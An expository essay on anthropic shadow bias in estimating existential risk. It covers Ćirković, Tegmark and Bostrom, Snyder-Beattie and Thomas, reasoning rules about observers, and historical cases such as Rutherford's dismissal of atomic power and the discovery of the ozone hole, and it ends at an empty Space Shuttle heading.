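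Suppose there are 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a volcano that has a probability P = 0.5 of erupting, and people survive an eruption with probability Q = 0.1. The volcano never erupts on 500 of the planets. It erupts on the other 500, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with someone to study the rocks, and they will find evidence of an eruption on only 50. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, but the frequency among planets with survivors is 1 in 11.

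In general, a fraction 1 − P of planets escape the eruption and a fraction PQ suffer it and survive. The chance that a survivor's past contains one is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

This is never higher than P. Dividing P by it gives what Ćirković and his co-authors call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ)/Q

For the eruption above, the ratio is 0.55/0.1 = 5.5. The ratio is larger for rarer events. With P = 0.01 and Q still 0.1, it is about 9.9, and survivors find the event in 0.1% of histories when its true chance is 1%. The ratio is much larger for more lethal events. If P stays at 0.01 and only one planet in a thousand survives the event, it is about 990, and it grows without limit as Q approaches 0. When Q is 0, no survivors find the event in their past, whether it is common or impossible. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for such events we should have "no confidence in historically based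 probability estimates".

The ratio compares the true chance with an average over many surviving planets. This does not establish that a person on one of those planets should raise their own estimate by the same factor, and Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that they should not.

### Several disasters in a row

A longer record doesn't cure the problem. Ćirković and colleagues extend the model to N periods, each with a chance α of a disaster, and each disaster with a chance β of killing everyone. The probability that a planet goes through exactly k disasters and still has observers is

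C(N, k) α^k (1 − α)^(N − k) (1 − β)^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters in N periods. Adding this up over every possible k gives (1 − αβ)^N, the chance that anyone is left at the end.

Suppose a planet has a 50% chance of a disaster in each of four periods (α = 0.5), and each disaster has a 90% chance of killing all observers (β = 0.9). Only about 9% of planets would still have observers at the end. Planets would average two disasters over the four periods, but the survivors would find an average of 0.36 in their records, and 68% of them would find none. A longer record would reduce ordinary sampling error but not this bias, because survivors would still find disasters in an average of 1 period out of 11, even though the true rate is 1 in 2.

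The number of disasters in the record is still evidence of how deadly they are. A planet that has survived several probably doesn't face very lethal ones, much as a long series of nuclear crises without a war is some evidence that safeguards work. If every value of the lethality β is equally likely beforehand, the estimate after k disasters is 1/(k + 2). This is 25% with two disasters on record. With none, the estimate stays at its starting value of 50%, because a record without disasters provides no evidence about lethality.

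With a uniform prior on α as well, the formula gives an estimate for α of (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule with no correction for lethality. Ćirković and his co-authors don't mention this further consequence. It fits badly with the advice to multiply historical estimates by 5.5 or more, and it is close to Thomas's argument.

### Craters and the timing of disasters

A disaster that doesn't kill everything can also prevent observers from existing. Life seems to need tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction, so a recent disaster can rule out our existence even if an older one of the same size does not. Ćirković and colleagues give the example of the impact at Chicxulub in Mexico, which probably caused the extinction of the dinosaurs 65 million years ago. Observers exist today despite that impact, but they probably could not have existed 2 million years after it. The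 shadow therefore extends to less severe disasters in the recent past than in the distant past.

On a plot of known craters by size and age, the corner for large, recent craters is empty, and Chicxulub is the one clear outlier. If an asteroid 100 km wide had hit the Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to discover the crater, so the lack of such a crater can't show that the danger is small.

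The lack of large, recent craters is weak evidence that selection has shaped the record. If impacts like Chicxulub came once every 100 million years, the chance of finding none in the last 10 million years would be 90%, even without selection. Ćirković and his co-authors call their plot of crater size against age only a possible illustration. Sandberg describes the boundary he draws on a similar plot as speculative, and points out that erosion has also removed many small, old craters.

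Selection could even make catastrophes look more frequent than they are. Ćirković suggests that a smaller impact at Chicxulub would have prevented humans from evolving, just as a larger one would have, because evolution would have taken a different path. If so, any human geologist would find an impact of roughly that size, even if such impacts are much rarer than Earth's history implies. He concedes in a footnote that the true rate of catastrophes might therefore be lower than the record indicates.

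### Which hazards it could affect

Ćirković and colleagues give three conditions for the bias. The hazard must have been able to destroy our species or its ancestors, its frequency must be uncertain enough, and estimates of that frequency must come largely from records on Earth. The last condition matters most in practice, because scientists can study many hazards using evidence from beyond Earth.

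| Hazard | Record on Earth | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Craters, shocked glass | Telescope surveys, craters on the Moon |
| Exploding stars | Chemical traces, for example in ice | Explosions in other galaxies |
| Passing stars and black holes | Earth's undisturbed orbit | Counts of stars near the Sun |
| Supervolcanoes | Collapsed craters, ash, ice cores | Little, since the volcanoes are on Earth too |

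A telescope count of asteroids would be the same whether or not one had hit the Earth before. Ćirković and his co-authors acknowledge that such surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the danger, though a population of large, dark objects might have escaped notice. The Moon's craters erode very slowly, but they are of limited use because in 2010 scientists could not date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about 4 billion years ago.

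Estimates of how often supervolcanoes erupt are the most exposed to the bias, since they depend heavily on deposits on Earth. But the size of the bias also depends on how lethal the eruptions are. Ćirković and his co-authors use Q = 0.1 for an eruption like Toba, which they thought might have cut the human population to about 1,000. Genetic evidence from other great apes suggests that Toba was much less dangerous. If humans had a 90% chance of surviving such an eruption, the ratio for P = 0.5 falls from 5.5 to 1.06.

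Sandberg also applies the idea to nuclear war. In his model, international tension rises or falls a step at random, with even odds, and a history ends if it reaches nuclear war. People in the surviving histories look back on more steps towards peace than towards war, especially in the distant past, and could conclude that tensions tend to ease. Sandberg adds that a war could have this effect without killing everyone, as long as it left far fewer people to look back.

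He also finds that the bias is negligible when few histories end in extinction. Even at the highest risk of full-scale nuclear war in Hellman's range, about two-thirds of histories would have reached today without one. Selection on that scale could make the nuclear age look somewhat calmer than it was but could not hide a large part of the risk. The bias would be severe only if nuclear war were much more likely than Hellman estimated.

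### Earth's late formation

Some hazards would leave no survivors. Physicists have considered *vacuum decay*, in which space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Astronomers can't count cases elsewhere, because light from one would arrive at the same moment as the destruction.

The question became practical when people worried that particle accelerators might trigger vacuum decay. Hut and Rees had argued in 1983 that cosmic rays collide at far higher energies than any accelerator could reach, and that the Earth and Moon have survived those collisions for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that observers would find their own planet intact no matter how often such collisions destroyed other planets. They say that a safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, makes the same error.

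In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) base their argument on the date when the Earth formed, which survival doesn't guarantee. If vacuum decay were frequent, few parts of the universe would last long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Let τ be the average time before such an event reaches a given place. Suppose a planet forms at time a after the Big Bang and has observers who work out its age a further time b later. The chance that nothing has destroyed the region by then is

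e^(−(a + b)/τ) = e^(−a/τ) × e^(−b/τ)

If observers take equally long to evolve on early and late planets, the factor with b is the same for both and cancels out, so the calculation doesn't require knowing how long evolution takes. Tegmark and Bostrom take a published estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, multiply it by e^(−a/τ), and rescale the result so the probabilities add up to 1.

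If the average time between sterilising events, τ, were 1 billion years, a planet that formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, as Earth did, would be about 60 times less likely to have observers than one that formed at 5 billion. The chance that observers would find themselves on a planet that formed as late as Earth or later is below 5% if τ is under 2.5 billion years, and below 0.1% if τ is under 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilising events happen less than once per billion years on average. Even at that limit, the chance of one by 2100 is 74 in a billion.

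The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, finds that they apply this argument too widely. A planet can't be hit by an asteroid before it exists. If a hazard acts only on planets that have already formed, the chance of survival depends on the planet's age and not on when it formed, so the factor e^(−a/τ) doesn't belong in the calculation. The Earth's late formation is then not evidence about the hazard. Kent's objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the bound for vacuum decay, because vacuum decay would also prevent planets from forming later in the region.

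It does undermine Sandberg's claim that the bound covers any random threat that prevents later observers, including threats nobody has thought of. It also affects two other accelerator scenarios, in which a small black hole or a clump of exotic "strange" matter swallows the planet. As a different check on these, Tegmark and Bostrom note that no other planet in the solar system has suffered this fate. Sandberg replies that a collapsing planet would probably release enough energy to sterilise the whole solar system, so nobody could expect to see one nearby. He prefers evidence from distant stars. If cosmic rays could set off such collapses, astronomers should see many more supernovae than they do.

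Tegmark and Bostrom also derive a limit on the risk from accelerators. They use an earlier safety report's claim that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which lowers the limit to one in a trillion a year. Kent points out that under the report's most cautious assumptions the factor is only 10. In either case, the limit excludes nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and any natural disaster that would kill all humans but leave the Earth habitable.

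### How large could the bias be?

The main evidence about the risk from natural disasters in general is still that *Homo sapiens* has survived for 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider how much selection could have distorted this evidence. They worry that if developing science always takes about 200,000 years, anyone able to date human fossils will find a long record of survival, even if most species like ours die out early.

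They use the word *observerhood* for the ability to collect and analyse data on one's own species' survival. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that humans reached observerhood before dying out. The result depends on how observerhood arises, so they try four models of that process.

In the simplest, it takes a single step with a constant chance θ per year, such as a lucky mutation that makes language possible. For an extinction rate μ and a record of t years, the likelihood becomes

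(1 + μ/θ)e^(−μt) − (μ/θ)e^(−(μ + θ)t)

If observers appear quickly, θ is large and this reduces to the uncorrected e^(−μt). As θ approaches 0, it becomes (1 + μt)e^(−μt). Setting that equal to 0.1 gives μt = 3.9, compared with 2.3 before the correction, so the bound on the extinction rate rises by a factor of 1.7. The table shows the formula's bounds for a 200,000-year record.

| Average time for observers to appear | Annual bound, relative likelihood 0.1 | Same bound over 74 years | Annual bound, relative likelihood one in a million |
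|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 87,000 | 0.085% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 79,000 | 0.094% | 1 in 14,000 |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 58,000 | 0.13% | 1 in 12,000 |
| Billions of years | 1 in 51,000 | 0.14% | 1 in 12,000 |

The bias stays small even when observers are extremely rare, because in a very dangerous world the few species that become observers must do so fast. Suppose species typically go extinct after 1,000 years but would need a million years on average to become observers. Nearly every species dies out first, and the few exceptions become observers after about 1,000 years, so they would look back on a much shorter past than 200,000 years. A long record is therefore still strong evidence against a high extinction rate.

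The second model lets the chance of observerhood rise over time, as it might if growing populations speed up cultural change. The third requires several steps in sequence, such as tools, then language, then writing. Both make early observers less likely and so allow more bias. With two steps in the same dangerous world, the surviving species would have a past of about 2,000 years, still far too short. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that a 200,000-year record is typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year only if there are about 16 steps, or if the chance of observerhood rises with the 13th power of time. Under either assumption, the probability of observers within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion.

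In the fourth model, a species needs a fixed time to produce observers. Those years carry no information about the extinction rate, because every species with observers has survived them. If the fixed time is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of the record count, and the bound at a relative likelihood of 0.1 rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200 a year. That would allow a 3.3% chance of natural extinction by 2100. If the fixed time is the full 200,000 years, the record provides no evidence about the extinction rate.

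Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. They also argue that it accepts that humans were extremely lucky to survive but rules out that they could have been lucky enough to develop science early. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of surviving for 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million by their formula, although they write 1 in 200 million. It would be very overconfident to claim that early science was even less likely than that.

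Their archaeological evidence is that modern human behaviour appeared at very different times in different places. It became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. The African evidence doesn't show that science could have arrived equally early, since people everywhere then went well over 100,000 years without it. But slow progress isn't enough to support the fixed-time model, which requires near certainty that no human population could have developed much faster. A gap of more than 100,000 years between populations makes that hard to believe.

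## The case that survival is ordinary evidence

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that selection barely changes their bounds unless science takes an almost fixed time to develop. Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the bounds needed no correction. He accepts that nobody could find a fatal catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this makes the past misleading. In his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence.

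He argues that long survival is evidence that disasters that might kill everyone are rare. He also argues that, for someone who takes survival as given, the recorded frequency of such disasters suggests a higher true rate. In his view these two effects cancel, so the recorded frequency is a good estimate of the true rate. He thinks Ćirković and colleagues concentrated on the gap between the record and the true rate, and neglected the evidence that survival provides.

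### A numerical check

A hypothetical planet's history consists of 110 periods, each with the same unknown chance P of a supervolcanic eruption. Its people know that they survive an eruption with probability Q = 0.1, the figure that Ćirković and colleagues used. Their geologists find that they have survived ten eruptions, so the observed frequency is 1 in 11. Survivors would typically find that frequency if P were 1 in 2, and multiplying 1 in 11 by the overconfidence ratio of 5.5 gives 1 in 2. A forecaster has to choose between 1 in 2 and 1 in 11 as the estimate of P.

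Suppose the forecaster takes survival for granted. The chance that a survived period contains an eruption is PQ/(1 − P + PQ), which is 1/11 if P = 1/2 and 1/101 if P = 1/11. The probability of exactly ten eruptions is then

C(110, 10) × (1/11)¹⁰ × (10/11)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

if P = 1/2, and

C(110, 10) × (1/101)¹⁰ × (100/101)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷

if P = 1/11. The record favours 1/2 by about 800,000 to 1.

But survival is far more probable on a quiet planet. The chance of surviving one period is 1 − P + PQ, which is 0.55 if P = 1/2 and about 0.918 if P = 1/11. Over 110 periods, survival is about 3 × 10^24 times as probable in the second case as in the first.

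| What the forecaster counts | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for 110 periods | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/11, by 3 × 10²⁴ to 1 |
| Ten eruptions, given survival | 0.13 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1/2, by 800,000 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1/11, by 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1 |

A forecaster who counts all the evidence should therefore prefer 1/11, unless they began with odds of more than 4 × 10¹⁸ to 1 on 1/2. The probability of the whole record shows why:

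C(110, 10) × P¹⁰ × (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ × Q¹⁰

The factor Q¹⁰ is the chance that people survive ten eruptions. It does not depend on P, so it does not affect which value of P fits best. The rest of the expression is the formula for ten heads in 110 tosses of a coin, which is highest at P = 1/11.

Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect. If the true chance is 1 in 2, survivors should expect to find about 1 eruption in 11 periods. That doesn't mean people who find 1 in 11 should conclude that the true chance is 1 in 2, because planets that dangerous hardly ever have survivors.

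He makes this claim only for long records, since the prior still has a lot of influence after a few periods. He also accepts that a frequency of zero is probably too low. If every eruption kills everyone, survivors will always find no past eruptions, and the true chance can't be below zero. But someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row is in the same position, even though nobody's existence depends on the coin. They should think that heads is very unlikely and that zero is probably a slight underestimate.

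### Fishing nets and centenarians

Much of the shadow's appeal comes from comparing it with other biased samples. In one of Thomas's examples, Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Her catch is no evidence about smaller fish. But suppose she knows that the net's makers designed it to catch every fish in that pond. The large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that can't be why her evidence is weak in the first. It is weak because the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish in the pond.

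Human survival does have something to do with the rate of fatal eruptions, so it resembles the specially designed net.

The comparison with survivorship bias can mislead in the same way. David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He would have found ten such people even if the diet were quite bad for the heart. If he had instead randomly picked ten young people who eat the diet and all of them had lived to 100, he would have good evidence for it.

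Neither version of David's study is exactly like the human case, as Thomas admits, so he approaches it through a series of simpler ones.

### From a coin to a volcano

Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate how often it lands heads. Each time his dog, Gemma, sees heads, there is a known chance that she barks, but she stays silent throughout. Her silence would be evidence of few heads only if Jacob had not counted them. Suppose he saw ten heads and Gemma had a 90% chance of barking at each. The chance of her staying silent was 0.1¹⁰ whether or not the coin is fair, so he should ignore her silence and rely on the frequency he observed.

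Jill lives safely on Mars. She studies the Earth, counts its eruptions, and finds that none killed everyone. Her position is like Jacob's, with an eruption in place of heads and extinction in place of a bark. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she could have observed any outcome there. Thomas concludes that she should trust the observed frequency too.

Jack lives on Earth and exists only because no eruption was fatal. He and Jill can share nearly everything they know, including the history of eruptions, the chance of surviving one, and the fact that both of them exist. The exception is Jack's knowledge that he himself is Jack. If he forgot which of the two he was, the eruption rate would give him no reason to favour either possibility. Remembering that he is Jack therefore gives him no evidence about the volcano, and he should agree with Jill.

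The comparison between Jack and Jill is the most persuasive part of the argument. Anyone who thinks the shadow affects only Jack has to explain why two people who agree on all the facts about a volcano should disagree about its next eruption.

### What this does to the earlier bounds

In their correction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans became observers before dying out. Thomas objects that this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, so they should have counted it. They also left out the fact that humans have already become observers. Let F(t) be the chance that a species still alive after t years has become an observer by then. With an extinction rate of μ, the likelihood that uses all the evidence is

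F(t) × e^(−μt)

F(t) does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels in any comparison between rates. This leaves the formula that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used before their correction. With it, their bound at a relative likelihood of 0.1 returns to 1 in 87,000 a year in all four of their models, including the fixed-time model, which had raised it to about 1 in 2,200.

A defender of the correction might say that anyone able to date fossils was bound to find a long past. Thomas replies that people learn this from biology and archaeology. If those sciences show that observers take a long time to develop, they also show that our ancestors survived that long, which is good evidence that extinction is rare.

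Tegmark and Bostrom had avoided using survival as evidence and relied on the date of the Earth's formation. Thomas thinks they could have used survival directly. No vacuum decay has reached this part of the universe in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, a figure he mistakenly calls the Earth's age. If the average wait for such an event is τ billion years, the chance of this is

e^(−13.7/τ)

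This falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5 billion years, whereas Tegmark and Bostrom reached 5% at 2.5 billion. Counting survival therefore almost halves the highest rate consistent with the evidence.

If he is right, the long survival of the Earth and Moon under cosmic rays is also evidence that particle accelerators are safe. Kent's objection to using the Earth's formation date would then matter less, because nobody would need that date to bound the risk.

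### When to match belief to chance

The argument assumes, as most people do without noticing, that confidence in an event should match its known chance. If Jacob knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, he should be 50% confident of heads before he sees the toss. Thomas assumes that Jill can reason about eruptions in the same way, even though eruptions affect how many people will ever live.

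To see why someone might object, suppose a fair coin decides whether 10 people exist (heads) or 100 (tails), and Jacob is one of them either way. He has forgotten who he is and gives heads a probability of 50%. He then learns that he is Jacob, which had a 1 in 10 chance if the coin landed heads and a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so his confidence in heads should rise to 10/11, or about 91%. To be 50% confident after learning who he is, he must start with a different figure, so his confidence can't match the coin's known chance both before and after.

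Thomas argues that people's credences should match known chances in normal situations, when they know who they are. For the bizarre state in which they don't, he is content to "let the chips fall where they may". If credences had to match the chances before people knew who they were, nobody could estimate the chance of heads without first working out how the toss might affect the number of people born.

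That seems a good reason, but he expects other philosophers to dispute it. Someone who sets their credences equal to the chances in the state of complete ignorance will reason differently about both Jack and Jill. The comparison between Jack and Jill would still hold, but it would no longer connect their cases to Jacob's ordinary coin.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some group. Philosophers also call this group a reference class, though it consists of observers rather than past cases. In the example of the 10 or 100 people, Jacob would use this assumption to assign heads a probability of 91%.

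Under the *self-indication assumption*, someone's existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Jacob would start by favouring tails 10 to 1, because tails creates ten times as many people. Learning that he is Jacob favours heads by the same factor, so he ends at 50%. Thomas reaches the same answer without relying on the self-indication assumption.

Both rules have consequences that many people find hard to accept. Self-sampling can support the *doomsday argument*, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon, because people alive today would be unusually early if trillions more were still to come. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, retells Bostrom's best-known objection to self-indication. In this thought experiment, scientists are divided between two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many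 observers as the other. A philosopher tells them the dispute is settled because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely.

Neither rule automatically produces an anthropic shadow. Suppose every planet has one generation before a possible catastrophe and, if people survive, another of equal size after it. The chance that the catastrophe kills everyone is either 90% on every planet or 10% on every planet, and the two are equally likely beforehand. For someone in the later generation, ordinary updating gives a 10% probability that the risk was 90%, because survival is nine times as likely under the lower risk. The table shows this probability under each of the two rules.

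| Rule | If there is one planet | If there are very many planets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 10% | 10% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 10% | 16% |
| Self-sampling only from the later generation | 10% | 50% |

Survival stops being evidence only in the bottom right corner. With very many planets, some people will reach the later generation even if the risk is 90%, so a person who considers only that generation learns nothing about the risk from being in it. David is in this position with his centenarians, and Jill would be too if she had searched thousands of planets for one that still had people on it.

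*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, reaches the same conclusion with algebra. It shows that the shadow requires a very large number of inhabited planets and a reference class limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history. There may well be many such planets, but "the same point" is hard to define outside a simple model. It could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants acquire language. The post also quotes Bostrom, who helped introduce the idea of the shadow, arguing elsewhere that respectable anthropic conclusions shouldn't depend heavily on the choice of reference class.

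The 16% in the table is still above the ordinary answer. The post attributes this kind of difference to the doomsday argument. If the risk is low, more people live after the danger, so anyone living before it is unusually early. Self-sampling therefore starts with a bias towards high risk, and when there are many planets, survival removes only part of that bias.

Burock doubts that observers need special rules. He argues that the same puzzles arise with marbles or wolves whenever nobody has specified how the sample was chosen. Suppose a forest has a single wolf pack, equally likely to have 5 or 10 members, and someone has guaranteed to show you a wolf. Seeing one is no evidence about the pack's size. If the forest instead has one pack of each size and you spot a wolf at random, it probably belongs to the larger pack. Survival is therefore informative when nobody was bound to be here to observe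 it, which is the case on a single planet.

### Roulette, coins and a diamond

*Against Anthropic Shadow* also considers what would follow if people should never be surprised to exist. Suppose you choose at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and another that fires once in 1,000. You point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. If your survival can't be evidence, you still have no idea which gun you are holding, and you should be willing to swap it for the other before a second round. But someone who keeps their gun has about a 1 in 2 chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who swaps has about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

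Jonas Moss, a commenter on the post, had defended the shadow by distinguishing a bird's view, which includes every possible history, even those in which everyone dies, from a worm's view, which includes only the histories in which the worm lives. Moss argued that the worm should therefore treat its survival as given. After the example of the guns, Moss conceded that it looks incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about a risk but not when deciding what to do about it. Moss later withdrew the defence but was still uncomfortable with the idea that we could have observed our own non-existence.

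The example also counters an argument by a commenter on another post, *Anthropically Blind*, that surviving Russian roulette gives the player information only when it is no longer useful. That would be true if the game were over, but humanity faces another round each year and has to decide which risks to take.

Evidence other than survival also matters, however. Another commenter on *Anthropically Blind* proposed a game with several coins. In a two-coin version, each coin either always lands tails or is fair, and you die if both land heads on the same toss. Suppose you have seen each coin land heads at least once, but never both at the same time. You know that both are fair, so the next toss has a 1 in 4 chance of killing you, even though you have survived every toss so far.

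The commenter took this to be an anthropic shadow. The reply was that you could replace death with finding a diamond in a box, and someone who had never found one would still conclude that the next toss had a 1 in 4 chance of producing it. In the original game, you learn about the danger from how each coin lands separately. An engineer learns about a reactor's danger in the same way when its two safety systems have each failed at different times. So someone can treat survival as ordinary evidence and still be alarmed by near misses.

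### Anthropic fragility

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks the anthropic shadow is real but that its most obvious consequence is fairly harmless. If a natural process sterilised half of all Earth-like planets every 100 million years, the Earth's chance of surviving for 4.5 billion years would be 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 35 trillion. Even so, the chance of the catastrophe happening by 2100 would be only about 1 in 2 million.

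He worries more about what he calls *anthropic fragility*. The Earth could be like an overinflated balloon that a small human action would burst. His definition requires a strong anthropic shadow, a slow build-up of something like pressure, and a threshold for disaster. Human activity must also be able to push the world over that threshold in some new way, and nobody must know where it is. Asteroids don't qualify, because people can do almost nothing to make a large impact more likely. His main example is global warming that tips the planet into a hot, humid state with an average temperature of about 65°C.

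Turchin considers the objection that we are more likely to be in a safer universe. If the half-life of Earth-like planets were 200 million years instead of 100 million, about 6 million times as many would have survived, though Turchin puts this ratio at 500 million. He replies that all habitable planets may share a minimum level of danger, so there might be no safer ones. But a forecaster would need strong independent evidence for that, because even someone who initially gave the safer universe a one-in-a-million chance should be about 86% confident of it after taking survival into account.

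He also suggests that intelligence is more likely to evolve on an unstable planet. If so, the chance of becoming an observer would depend on how dangerous the planet is, so the factor F(t) would no longer cancel from the likelihood. Survival would then be weaker evidence of safety than Thomas claims. This is a more promising way to defend some kind of correction, but it needs evidence that danger speeds up the evolution of intelligence.

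Concern about human actions doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow, because a system that has long been stable may still fail when people disturb it. Turchin criticises climate researchers who infer that high temperatures don't trigger runaway warming because life flourished in the very warm mid-Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago. He thinks they ignore survival bias. If survival is ordinary evidence, they are right to count that period, though one warm period can't rule out a substantial risk. It is also much weaker evidence about higher temperatures, or about carbon dioxide rising faster than it did then.

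### Hazards that have just appeared

Both sides should agree that a long record of survival is no evidence about a hazard that did not exist at the time. Suppose a laboratory creates a pathogen today that has either no chance of causing extinction or a 10% chance each year. Humans were equally likely to survive the past 200,000 years in either case, so that record does not change the odds between them. One safe year favours the harmless pathogen by only 1.1 to 1, and ten safe years favour it by about 2.9 to 1.

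The dispute over the shadow therefore matters much more for natural hazards than for man-made ones, whose record is short whichever side is right.

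## Technological dangers missed and false alarms

Most new hazards come from technology. Critics of status-quo forecasts often cite experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived, while people who distrust warnings cite disasters that experts predicted but that never happened. The table lists four well-known cases of each.

| Case | Forecast | Method | Outcome | Where the error lay |
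|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic power | Rutherford, 1933: no useful power by known means | Theory | Reactor in 1942, bomb in 1945 | Theory, which lacked a mechanism |
| Ozone layer | US National Research Council, 1984: eventual global loss of 2% to 4% | Theory, in chemical models | Antarctic spring ozone down by about a third, reported in 1985 | Theory, which lacked some reactions |
| Space Shuttle | NASA managers, before 1986: 1 loss in 100,000 flights | Engineering judgment | 2 losses in 135 flights | Engineering estimate |
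| Reactors | WASH-1400, 1975: 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years | Engineering model | 3 accidents in roughly 19,000 reactor-years | Engineering model, probably too low |
| Nuclear explosions | C. P. Snow, 1960: almost certain within ten years | Informal statistics | None by 1970, apart from tests | A guessed hazard rate |
| Famine | Paul Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions dead in the 1970s | Theory and extrapolated trends | A few million dead | Theory of food supply |
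| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, 1974: possible new diseases, no probability given | Theory | No known outbreak | Unclear |
| Grey goo | Eric Drexler, 1986: runaway replicating machines, no date given | Theory | Nobody has built one | Untested |

None of the eight forecasters went wrong by relying on a count of similar cases. Such a count existed for the Shuttle and the reactors, so we can check whether it would have given a better forecast.

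### Rutherford and atomic power

Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, spoke to the British Association on 11 September 1933. *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), called hopes of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, in which Rutherford limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge.

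He had good reasons for the narrower claim. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but as Rutherford explained in a later lecture, only about one proton in 100 million caused one. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the experimenter puts in

10⁸ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁴ electron volts

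for every 1.7 × 10⁷ that come out, a return of about one part in 6 million. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls his statement perfectly reasonable in context and compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN.

The calculation was right about proton beams, but it didn't cover a reaction that keeps itself going. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of one. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If a reaction started by one neutron released two more, it could spread without any accelerator. Nobody knew of an element that would do this until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium. Enrico Fermi demonstrated a self-sustaining uranium pile nine years after Rutherford's speech (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*), and the United States tested a bomb in July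 1945, less than twelve years after the speech.

Rutherford had once used an argument closer to a base rate. He told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet." This is the argument from survival again, and it works only for conditions that have already occurred in nature. Earth's survival is good evidence that ordinary rock doesn't explode, but not that a stack of purified uranium and graphite is harmless. A natural chain reaction had run in a uranium deposit in Gabon about 2 billion years ago, though nobody discovered this until 1972.

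The chemist Frederick Soddy warned in 1903 that the Earth was a storehouse of atomic explosives, so by 1933 people had been discussing the release of atomic energy for 30 years without anyone achieving it. Sevilla and Erdil's formula then gives a 12/42, or 29%, chance of success in the next 12 years. This looks much better than Rutherford's dismissal of the idea as moonshine. But the formula would give the same 29% to any other 30-year-old hope, however unpromising, so it gives Rutherford's critics little support.

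Physicists also disagreed at the time. Albert Einstein called the effort to harness nuclear energy fruitless in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. But Lev Landau said in 1934 that a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons would be enough, and Ernest Lawrence thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". A forecaster who had asked several physicists would have had reason to assign some probability to success.

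### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down in the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Over the next decade, the US National Research Council's model-based estimates of the average global ozone loss after many decades of continued emissions rose from about 7% to more than 16%, then fell to between 2% and 4%.

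In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. The theory that chlorine destroys ozone was correct, but models based on it greatly underestimated how fast this could happen in one place because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. These clouds form in the extreme cold of the polar winter, and the reactions turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone quickly once the sun returns.

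A base rate from the Antarctic station's record would not have predicted the ozone loss either, because ozone there had varied little from the 1950s until the loss began. A NASA satellite had recorded the fall, but its software marked very low readings as suspect because the programmers had assumed that ozone would stay within the range seen before. This was a sensible way to catch instrument faults, but it may have delayed the discovery.

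### The Space Shuttle

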